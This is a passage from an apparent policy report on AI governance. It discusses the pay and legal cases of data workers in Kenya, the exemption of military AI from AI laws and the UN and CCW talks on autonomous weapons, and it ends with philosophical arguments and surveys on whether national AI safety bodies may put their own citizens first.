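
Platform workers face somewhat different problems. Fairwork (2025), a project based in Oxford and Berlin, scores platforms out of ten for pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. It examined 16 platforms using public documents, evidence from managers and a survey of 776 workers in 100 countries. Appen, which supplies AI training data, scored 3, Remotasks 2 and Amazon Mechanical Turk 0.

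Fairwork gave Remotasks two points, both for conditions and none for pay. Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, told AFP (2025) that it pays at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. The score and the claim could both be right, because a missing point means only that Fairwork lacked good enough evidence to award it. An hourly rate can also overstate pay if it excludes unpaid time spent looking for tasks.

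Fairwork's scores show that standards can improve. Platforms made 56 changes after the previous report in 2023, compared with 17 in the round before. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, rose from 1 to 8 after rewriting its terms of service. But the scores of the platforms most closely tied to AI changed little. In 2023 Appen had also scored 3, Remotasks 1 and Mechanical Turk 0, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

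### The Kenyan court cases

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022 over pay, mental health support and union-busting. In January 2023 Meta decided to close Sama's moderation hub there, eliminating more than 200 jobs, according to a timeline by Nothias, a researcher at New York University. Two months later, more than 180 moderators sued for unfair dismissal. They also alleged that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama.

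Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. Judge Byram Ongaya disagreed in an interim ruling in June 2023 and called Facebook the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British group that supported the claimants. Mediation failed, and in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal confirmed that the cases could go to trial there.

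In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director and several of Sama's witnesses to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). After nearly four years, the court had not decided whether the claims of forced labour, trafficking and psychological harm were true. Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. Another 30 former moderators have since sued for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

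The most direct comparison with pay in richer countries comes from court papers, in which the moderators claim that they earned about $2.20 an hour while colleagues in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20 for similar work, according to Business Today. These are one side's figures, and prices are lower in Kenya. But even if a dollar bought two and a half times as much in Nairobi, $2.20 would be worth $5.50, less than a third of $18.

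The contrast in health protection may be smaller. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court ruling that attributed a moderator's mental illness to work, and a settlement by Meta over similar injuries. Rich countries have evidently tolerated some of the same harm at home, although their courts seem to have provided remedies sooner.

Kenyan workers have also seen how quickly a client can end a contract. In February 2026 Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers that they had been labelling intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Less than two months after the story appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 employees, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that the contract had supported a large share of Sama's Nairobi workforce.

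The timing alone doesn't prove that Meta was reacting to the complaints in 2023 or 2026. Meta said in 2026 that Sama did not meet its standards, and a client might have a good reason to leave a contractor that handled private footage badly. But workers in Nairobi who are considering talking to a journalist now know that a thousand colleagues could lose their jobs afterwards. Moving the work doesn't reliably end the disputes, since AFP reports that moderators in Ghana and Spain have also taken legal action against Meta.

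### Rules that could apply

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has ten core conventions, which cover the right to organise and bargain, forced labour, child labour, discrimination and, since 2022, health and safety. All ILO members must respect the basic principles, but only states that ratify a convention accept its detailed duties, and the United States has ratified two of the ten. The conventions also place most of the responsibility on the country where the work happens, so Kenya has to inspect an office in Nairobi, while the American government has no matching duty to check what OpenAI's contractors pay there.

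In June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, which Human Rights Watch (2026) called the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work. Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work* reports a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The convention covers pay, safety, social security and management by algorithm. It protects both employees and self-employed workers (Eurofound, 2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the types of work the convention addresses.

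ILO conventions normally come into force a year after two states have ratified them, so this one almost certainly binds no state yet. It may also cover Remotasks workers more clearly than Sama's, because a moderator with an employment contract and a human manager doesn't obviously work for a digital platform. A government could use that doubt to exclude outsourcing companies. Equidem's *Realising Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2025) warned before the vote that Meta and OpenAI get many of their data workers through such companies.

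The EU's due diligence directive would make the client responsible, by requiring large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and act on them. Data labelling for a model sold in Europe would probably count. When the EU adopted the directive in 2024, it covered European companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. Amendments agreed in December 2025 raised those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, dropped the EU-wide rules on civil liability, and delayed the duties until July 2029.

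The directive covers a foreign company only if it earns more than €1.5 billion a year inside the EU. That should include Meta and Microsoft, but smaller AI developers may not be covered. National authorities, not the EU's AI Office, will enforce the directive. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document how they labelled their data, but not what they paid the labellers.

A Kenyan bill from 2024 would make the outsourcing company, rather than its foreign client, liable for workers' claims. In December 2024, according to Time, President William Ruto told a meeting in Nairobi that the law had changed so that nobody would take outsourcing companies to court again, but the bill was still before the Senate.

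Kenyan judges have strengthened workers' rights. One ruling allowed outsourced workers to join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). Another held that restructuring alone does not justify layoffs (Ndege, 2026, *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs*). These rulings help people who still have a Kenyan employer, but they can't make a foreign client renew a contract.

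### Kenya as a host country and a member of the Network

Kenya's government has good reasons to want data work. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% among Kenyans aged 15 to 34, and an estimate that 1.9 million Kenyans do digital work of some kind. Pidoux and colleagues describe a policy of promoting outsourcing to create jobs for young people, which has favoured companies such as Sama. The national average wage may be the wrong comparison for data workers' pay, because the realistic alternative for many of them is a worse job or none.

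For *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 experienced online freelancers in Kenya and interviewed 20 of them. They gave fairly good ratings to work-life balance, safety and learning new skills, but poor ones to steady income, social protection and having a say. Most had degrees, and their work ranged from coding to marketing, so the results may not apply to people who screen violent videos. Latif warns that satisfaction may show only that a job is better than the alternatives, not that it is adequate.

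Academic projects, like large technology companies, can pay low rates. For *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, researchers published what they paid annotators because they considered pay central to ethical annotation. Three Kenyan graduates earned between $10.47 and $13.92 a day. Over 22 working days, that would come to $230 to $306, close to the most common pay in Wilson and colleagues' survey. The Indian annotators earned $4.40 a day. The samples are tiny, but the difference suggests why the Kenyan government might fear that higher wages would send contracts elsewhere.

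This fear complicates Kenya's role in the Network. Kenyan officials helped write and check joint tests, so they could also ask other members to look at how developers treat data workers. But they represent a government that is competing for the developers' contracts, so if Kenya doesn't raise the subject, its silence isn't evidence that the workers are content.

Kenya would have less to fear from raising its labour standards if other host countries raised theirs at the same time. If Kenya, Ghana, India and the Philippines all ratified and enforced Convention No. 193, a client would save less by moving work from one to another. As in the assurance game, each government would need some confidence that the others would keep to the agreement, and a country that stayed outside could still undercut them.

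African researchers have proposed a safety agenda that gives such problems more attention. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) lists labour disruption and dependence on foreign companies among the continent's AI risks. It recommends an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages and a yearly forum under the African Union. It also recommends that policy start from the rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic effects, a group that could easily include data workers. At present, few African governments could carry out such a programme. Only 26.8% of the states assessed had taken any concrete action on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

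AISI and CAISI could ask developers who give them a model to test how many people screened disturbing material for it, for how many hours a day and with what support. This would be a modest step, short of labour inspection. Wilson and colleagues recommend that companies report the human toll of their data work, and a safety body could publish the answers without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Developers could refuse, however, and after losing access to new models in September 2026, AISI may prefer to limit its requests to the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

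Safety bodies have more control over the treatment of people who test models for them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* applies research on content moderators to people who deliberately provoke harmful answers from AI systems. It describes a contract moderator who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see a psychiatrist because she lacked the necessary insurance. A government that hires contractors to test models could write health cover into their contracts.

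## Humanitarian rules and the exemption of military AI

Governments have deliberately left military AI out of laws on AI. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both exempt it, and the UN's scientific panel covers only civilian uses. In November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft on AI governance, also about non-military AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Armies that use AI must still obey international humanitarian law, which is much older than these AI rules, and governments have argued since 2014 about whether that law is enough.

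### Four rules and a machine that suggests targets

In a hypothetical example, an army buys software that searches drone footage for enemy trucks and recommends which ones to strike. An officer approves or rejects each recommendation. The area contains 100 enemy trucks and 9,900 civilian vehicles. The software recognises 90% of the enemy trucks and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian vehicles, so it makes 90 correct recommendations and 198 wrong ones. Only about 31% of its recommended targets are military, even though it is right about 98% of the civilian vehicles.

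Under the rule of distinction, an army may attack only fighters and military objects, and must treat a person as a civilian if their status is in doubt. An officer who approved the whole list would order strikes on 198 civilian vehicles.

The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to call off the attack if it turns out not to be. Suppose the officer checks each recommendation against a second source, and this catches 95% of the software's errors but also leads the officer to reject 10% of its correct recommendations. The army then strikes 81 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones, so 89% of its targets are military. The law sets no minimum time for this check, and an officer who is rushed or trusts the software too much might catch only half of the errors, which would lower the share to 45%.

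Attacking a truck may be unlawful even if it has been correctly identified as a military target. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are near a truck parked beside a school, but there is no formula for how many civilian deaths destroying it would justify, and the law leaves that judgement to the commander.

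The fourth rule requires a state that adopts a new weapon to check, before any fighting, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes this review a legal duty for many states (Human Rights Watch, *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2026). The United States, India and Israel have not joined that protocol, though the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. Governments rarely publish these reviews. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers software that only recommends targets, and a review may be out of date as soon as the developer updates the software.

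### The exemptions and what they leave in force

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company does the work. The truck-finding software would be exempt if only armies used it. If the developer also sold it to a city for managing traffic, the Act would apply to that use. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU still has duties under the Act for that model even if an army also builds a targeting tool on it, but those duties don't cover the targeting.

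Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence. It also lets each country choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that the country still respects international law, human rights and its own democratic institutions. An intelligence agency that uses AI to sort phone records could therefore be exempt from the convention but would still have to respect the right to privacy.

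These exemptions partly follow from older legal limits, so they are weaker evidence of a new wish to protect military AI than they seem. The Council of Europe's founding statute has excluded national defence since 1949, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. In the AI Act's preamble, EU lawmakers argued that public international law was the more suitable framework for AI used with lethal force. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a government could not escape EU law merely by citing national security, so the lawmakers could probably have kept some duties for private companies that supply security agencies, and they chose not to.

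Humanitarian law applies to military AI whether or not an AI law does. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions are part of customary law, so they bind even states that have not joined the 1977 protocol. In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), governments affirmed that humanitarian and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by a group of government experts (CCW GGE on LAWS), adds that the duties fall on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines", so an officer who approves a strike can't blame the software. Under the draft, general principles of international law still protect civilians and combatants where no treaty covers a weapon.

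The exemptions remove most of the work that AI law requires in advance. From December 2027, a company that sells hiring software in the EU will have to manage the software's risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. For targeting software, the only check may be a confidential review by the army that wants to buy it. Courts can punish war crimes afterwards, but the United States, China, Russia and India do not belong to the International Criminal Court.

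### Votes at the General Assembly

The UN defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The truck-finding software is not one of them as long as the officer really decides. Since 2023 the General Assembly has passed a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons every year.

| Vote in the full Assembly | For | Against | Abstaining | US | China | Russia | India |
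|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Abstained | Against | Against |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Abstained | Against | Abstained |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |

Support grew and then stayed high. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a similar count for 2026. But a government could vote in favour and still oppose a treaty. In 2025 the Assembly encouraged more discussion and asked for further work on a draft "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024) reports that more than 100 countries considered a treaty necessary, well below the 152 that had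 just voted for the resolution.

The United States moved from support to opposition between 2024 and 2025, after its change of government. It did the same on a broader resolution about military AI, whose main practical step was to arrange three days of talks, and which passed in the full Assembly by 167 votes to 5. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation said this resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

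Britain and France joined the United States in voting against a third resolution, which demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. All three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes don't necessarily mean they reject the principle. They may have objected to other parts of the text, or to the Assembly telling them what to do.

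China has abstained every year. In a 2022 working paper it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by themselves. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would hardly change what China or anyone else planned to build, because few armies would want such a weapon.

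India voted against the first resolution, abstained on the second, and neither opposed nor abstained on the third. It has argued that a binding treaty would be premature, and that talks belong in a forum that weighs military needs as well as humanitarian concerns. The change in its votes may not mean that its position has softened, since Events in Focus (2026) lists India with Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States as countries that have consistently blocked treaty negotiations.

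### The Geneva talks

India's preferred forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't be aimed properly. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In early September 2026 the CCW's expert group met for the last time before a review conference. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put the group's text in doubt. The group still agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

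Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war had not been designed for automated targeting decisions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

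The United States wanted five more years of expert work on a non-binding text. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes at length from the US working paper of 4 November, which argued that existing law already applies, that non-binding rules are quicker to update, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. The working paper also argued that autonomy, used properly, can "reduce the risks to civilians".

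Russia also relied on existing law and raised procedural objections. It cited an earlier paper in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November, a day late. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker over the last two days. The "protocol" became an "instrument", which could be binding or not. At about 2 a.m. the text still called on states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone, reportedly because Russia would accept neither.

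Russia's chief delegate reportedly claimed that Moscow had given the delegation no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected this was the tactic Putnam described in the Panama Canal talks, but they couldn't know whether the claim was true. Løvold's account of who objected to what is less certain than the final text, because the meeting was closed and Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

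The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States had got what they wanted. That seems more accurate for Russia than for the United States, which had asked for five years and a non-binding result but accepted two years with the question left open. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

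Supporters of a treaty may be able to get around the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, points out that under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of its parties, now 65, can call a negotiating conference open to all states. During the review conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. However, Article 8 requires parties to adopt new protocols in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus, and opponents would probably insist on consensus again. A separate treaty, like those on landmines and cluster bombs, would avoid this requirement but would start without the countries that make most of the weapons.

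### The summit on responsible military AI

Governments also discuss military AI at summits that produce only non-binding commitments. These commitments cover software like the truck-finder as well as autonomous weapons. The most recent summit was in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed a list of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

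About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a more general call to action at the first of these summits, in 2023. In 2024 a similar number endorsed a second text, but China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to fall behind their adversaries.

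The American refusal weakens the argument in the US working paper from November. If the United States opposed treaties mainly because soft rules adapt faster, voluntary principles should have been easy to accept. It may simply prefer soft rules that it has written itself. In 2023 it wrote voluntary principles based on Pentagon policy, and in a submission to the UN it cited their ten measures as a basis for international dialogue.

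### What safety bodies do for defence agencies

National AI safety bodies work closely with defence and intelligence agencies, but almost entirely on civilian models. CAISI's mandate requires this cooperation, and France's defence and security secretariat helps steer the French institute. When the British government renamed AISI, it announced that the institute would assess frontier AI risks with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. The EU's AI Office is the exception, since military systems are outside the law it enforces.

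This work aims to find out what a criminal or a hostile state could do with a model. None of it appears to examine how the armed forces of a body's own country use one. Neither these bodies nor the Network seems to have published a test of whether an AI system helps its users comply with humanitarian law. Some may do such work in secret, but their mandates do not require it.

Military AI is exempt for sensible reasons. Military lawyers already review weapons, and nobody can judge proportionality from a set of test questions, because it depends on the particular attack. A civilian tester would also need access to classified footage and to the army's real procedures.

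But part of the problem is measurement, which is what safety bodies do best. A tester could measure how often the truck-finding software flags civilian vehicles and whether the error rate rises in bad weather or unfamiliar towns. It could also measure how many of those errors officers catch when they have 20 seconds instead of two minutes. In the Network's joint tests, models' safeguards varied with language. An army that used a model to summarise intercepted calls would want to know whether the model's accuracy also varied with language. A safety body could publish the method for such tests and give the results only to the defence ministry.

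### The arguments over exemption

Supporters of exempting military AI worry first about secrecy. Civilian AI law relies on technical documents, logs and incident reports. If a report showed that truck-finding software missed vehicles under a certain type of netting, the enemy would use that netting to hide its vehicles. This is a good reason not to publish such reports, and perhaps not to send them to a civilian regulator in Brussels, but it is a much weaker reason to have no rules.

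The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop humanitarian law, mostly wants limits on how armies use autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. For the rest, it wants human supervision and limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of use. An army can follow such rules without revealing any code. Secrecy is a more serious problem for verification, because a legal weapon and an illegal one may differ by one software setting, which is much harder for a foreign inspector to check than the number of missile launchers.

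Deterrence is a stronger argument. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that American officials feared a treaty would hobble the countries that complied with it. Countries near Russia seem to share some of this fear. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained on the 2024 resolution, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The three Baltic states, Poland and Finland have since left the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Autonomy also has an obvious defensive use in Ukraine, where jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot.

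The ICRC's proposals leave a good deal of room for defence, since they would allow autonomous weapons against incoming missiles and, within limits, against tanks. Supporters of a treaty can also point to the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, though giving those up was a small sacrifice. Governments adopted that ban before any army had used such weapons widely, and Russia, China and the United States have all joined it. The deterrence argument therefore seems convincing against a total ban but fairly weak against a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict, because armies have their own reasons not to want those. A ban on targeting people is harder to judge, because it could matter a great deal to a country facing a larger army.

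Existing law prohibits armies from using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, but it doesn't specify how much control a person must keep, which weakens the claim that existing law is enough. One army could read the requirement to do "everything feasible" as a careful check of every target, and another as a single approval for a swarm of drones that will search a town for six hours. The ICRC wants binding rules to preserve "meaningful human control", and after the review conference it said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate them.

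If existing law already requires such control, writing it down should be little burden to a law-abiding army. The United States replies that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that a premature rule could ban systems that protect civilians, such as a missile that turns away when it detects a school bus. Some weapons may well protect civilians in this way, but the evidence would have to come from tests and combat records that the armed forces keep to themselves, so neither outsiders nor most of the governments in Geneva can check the claim.

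Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out software that only suggests targets. Edwards notes that much of the AI used in Ukraine and the Middle East helps human operators instead of replacing them. *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warned that states may be missing a chance to align the autonomous weapons talks with wider discussions of military AI. For the truck-finding software, a stricter national review would help sooner than a treaty. A government could require its army to measure the software's errors together with those of the officers who use it, and to do so again after every major update.

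## Arguments for and against putting citizens first

A national AI safety body can often favour its own citizens without breaking any law, because labour treaties place most duties on the country where the work happens and AI laws exempt armies. Philosophers disagree about whether this is morally acceptable when it leaves people abroad worse off, but most of those who defend priority for citizens still distinguish between helping foreigners less and harming them.

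If putting citizens first only means giving their interests more weight, the distinction between harming foreigners and not helping them disappears. Suppose a minister counts a citizen's gain three times as heavily as a foreigner's. The minister would choose 10 units of help at home over 25 abroad, because the 10 units count as 30. But with the same weights, the minister would also approve a project that gives citizens 10 units of benefit and does 25 units of harm to foreigners. Defenders of priority for citizens generally accept the first result and reject the second, so they need a separate limit on harm.

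A body that warns British hospitals about a software flaw before it warns foreign ones is giving foreigners less help. If it tested an attack on a foreign hospital's live network to learn how to protect British ones, it would be harming that hospital. Giving British hospitals a patch early is harder to classify, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and then use it against foreign hospitals that haven't been warned.

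### Goodin's lifeguard

A state must sometimes treat foreigners better than its own citizens. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, pointed out that a state may conscript its citizens but generally not foreigners, and may let factory fumes damage its own people's property but not property across the border. American law, for example, capped the liability of civilian nuclear operators at $560 million. If a reactor in Detroit had melted down and polluted Canada, that cap would not have limited the damages owed to Canadians under international law.

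In these examples, a state must be more careful not to harm foreigners than citizens, so citizenship does not simply strengthen every duty. Goodin rejected one possible explanation, that a country is like a club whose members accept some harms in return for larger benefits. Such a club would have to admit every foreign worker who contributes, and would have no reason to keep citizens whose severe disabilities mean they will never contribute.

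Goodin's account starts from duties that everyone owes to everyone. If a hundred people on a beach all tried to rescue a drowning swimmer, they would get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard's special duty gets all its moral force from the general duty to save people. In the same way, states look after their own citizens because dividing the work protects people better than having every government look after everyone.

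This justifies giving citizens a good deal of priority. The British government can concentrate on British patients and expect Kenya's government to protect data workers in Nairobi. But this division of labour works only if everyone has a competent protector. Goodin compared people without one to a hospital patient who, through a clerical error, is on no doctor's list and so becomes the responsibility of all the doctors. Kenyan data workers have a government with labour laws and courts, but it also competes for developers' contracts, so it may protect them only half-heartedly.

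One objection is that states differ greatly in their ability to protect people. Assigning the poorest people to the governments with the least money doesn't look like an efficient way to meet our general duties to others. Goodin's answer was that the world should help or reorganise states that can't do the job. That is consistent, but it makes the case for putting citizens first depend on help that rich countries often don't give.

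Others think Goodin's account dismisses the special duties it should explain. Seglow (2010) describes special duties between associates as grounded in the relationship itself. A parent who feeds a child only because an efficient system assigned the child to that parent seems to have misunderstood parenthood. Goodin could reply that citizens, unlike parents and children, are mostly strangers to each other, which seems a fairly strong reply for a country of 60 million people. He also accepted that national feeling can be a good reason to draw a border in a particular place, but denied that it creates the duties.

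### Miller and Nagel on nations and states

In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), David Miller argued that members of a nation share an identity and a way of life, which gives them stronger duties to one another than to outsiders. He also held that a nation that governs itself is responsible for the results of its choices. If two countries start out equally rich and one invests while the other spends, the first has no general duty to even out the difference later. By this reasoning, British taxpayers who have paid for a good testing body may keep some of the advantage it brings them.

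Critics object that individuals rarely choose national policy. A 20-year-old in Nairobi had no say in decisions that shaped Kenya's economy before she was born, including some made by a colonial government. Miller replied with the example of an employee-run factory that pollutes a river. Employees who voted for a cleaner process and lost still share the benefits, so they should share the cost of cleaning up. As Miller recognised, the comparison works best for democracies and much less well for people under colonial or autocratic rule.

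Miller's view also limits how far a country may put its own citizens first. Every country must respect basic human rights abroad, and someone has to help people who fall below that minimum. Who should help depends partly on who caused the problem, who benefited from it and who can fix it. A safety body that buys cheap ratings benefits from the raters' low pay and may be able to raise it, even if it did nothing to cause the poverty behind it.

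Thomas Nagel reached a similar conclusion without relying on national identity. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Nagel argued that a state owes its citizens a justification for the inequalities its laws produce, because it forces them to obey those laws and claims to act in their name. No world government claims to act in everyone's name, so in Nagel's view people in different states have no duty of justice to make their incomes more equal. According to Lowry's *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* (2008), Nagel called this a "political" view of justice, as opposed to a "cosmopolitan" one, and took John Rawls's theory as the main example.

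Nagel still thought that everyone has a duty to relieve extreme need abroad and to refrain from violence, enslavement and coercion. By this reasoning, a safety body needn't pay a rater in Nairobi as much as one in London, but it must not profit from forced labour.

A. J. Julius objected that under Nagel's theory, tyrants could escape the demands of justice if they stopped pretending to act in their subjects' name. Nagel had partly anticipated this, and suggested that even colonial rulers usually claim to govern for the good of the people they rule. But the theory then makes people's rights depend heavily on what their rulers claim.

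Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel raised a different objection, that many duties are possible between emergency relief and full equality. Governments that write rules together might, for instance, owe some consideration to everyone who will have to follow them. This is probably the more important objection for AI, because countries that send nobody to a standards committee may end up using the standards it writes. Nagel treated international rules mostly as bargains between states, each of which answers to its own people. That describes a trade deal between the EU and the United States better than a standard Kenya had no part in writing.

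### An unelected body and its mandate

Even if a country owes more to people abroad, it doesn't follow that a technical office should decide to provide it. Ministers, who answer to voters, have given the staff of AISI and CAISI the job of testing AI models. The staff know about cyberattacks and statistics but have no particular expertise in Kenyan wages. If they spent public money on their own moral causes, voters would struggle to hold anyone responsible. Goodin's account supports this argument. He wrote that when a lifeguard does a poor job, in all but the most serious cases, changing the assignment is a matter for "another level" and "another forum".

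But a mandate lists an office's tasks and leaves out most of what the office must avoid while doing them. CAISI's six tasks don't mention theft, but nobody would conclude that it may test models on stolen computers. Similarly, the American and British mandates don't mention labour standards, but that doesn't permit either body to buy work from a contractor that cheats its staff. A body would exceed its mandate by setting up a programme to raise wages across Kenya, but not by checking how its own contractor treats people.

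The democratic argument is also stronger for some bodies than for others. CAISI's aims come from a press release, not an act of Congress. Staff should still follow lawful instructions from an elected government's minister, but those instructions are weak evidence that the public has chosen American dominance over cooperation.

### What voters and security officials want

Surveys can test that claim, at least roughly. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked Americans whom they would trust with advanced AI. Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported on whom Americans wanted as partners. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) concerns American leadership. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed security practitioners,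 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. A British poll by Public First made people choose between leading and acting responsibly.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | "who would you trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI | "None of the above" came first; multinational and public-private partnerships got over half of the other answers |
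| Vigers and Lall | Nationally representative US adults, 2025 | How the US should advance its AI technology | 42% with a broad coalition, 19% with its closest allies, 14% alone |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | How important it is for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US security practitioners, April–July 2026 | Whether the US should pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons | 61% yes, 10% no, 17% uncertain |
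| Public First | UK adults | Stay at the frontier, or develop AI responsibly even if countries like China take the lead | 39% frontier, 43% responsible development |

Most Americans seem to want both leadership and partners. In the Gallup survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, yet only 14% wanted it to work alone, including just 19% of Republicans. Sargent and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of American leadership out of ten. Each extra point was associated with about 18% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and about 26% higher odds of choosing the US government. People who care more about leadership are therefore somewhat more drawn to their own government, but they don't reject partnerships.

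Americans also put safety rules ahead of speed. In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found a similar preference among 1,741 registered voters in February 2026. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because support can vary with how the question is asked. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of AI in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

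The security practitioners were more doubtful that cooperation works. Most supported arms control, but only 44% had confidence in international coordination to prevent an AI catastrophe, the lowest figure for any safeguard in the survey. Testing and evaluation had the highest, at more than 70%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supported the project, so the sample may overrepresent people in the profession who worry about AI.

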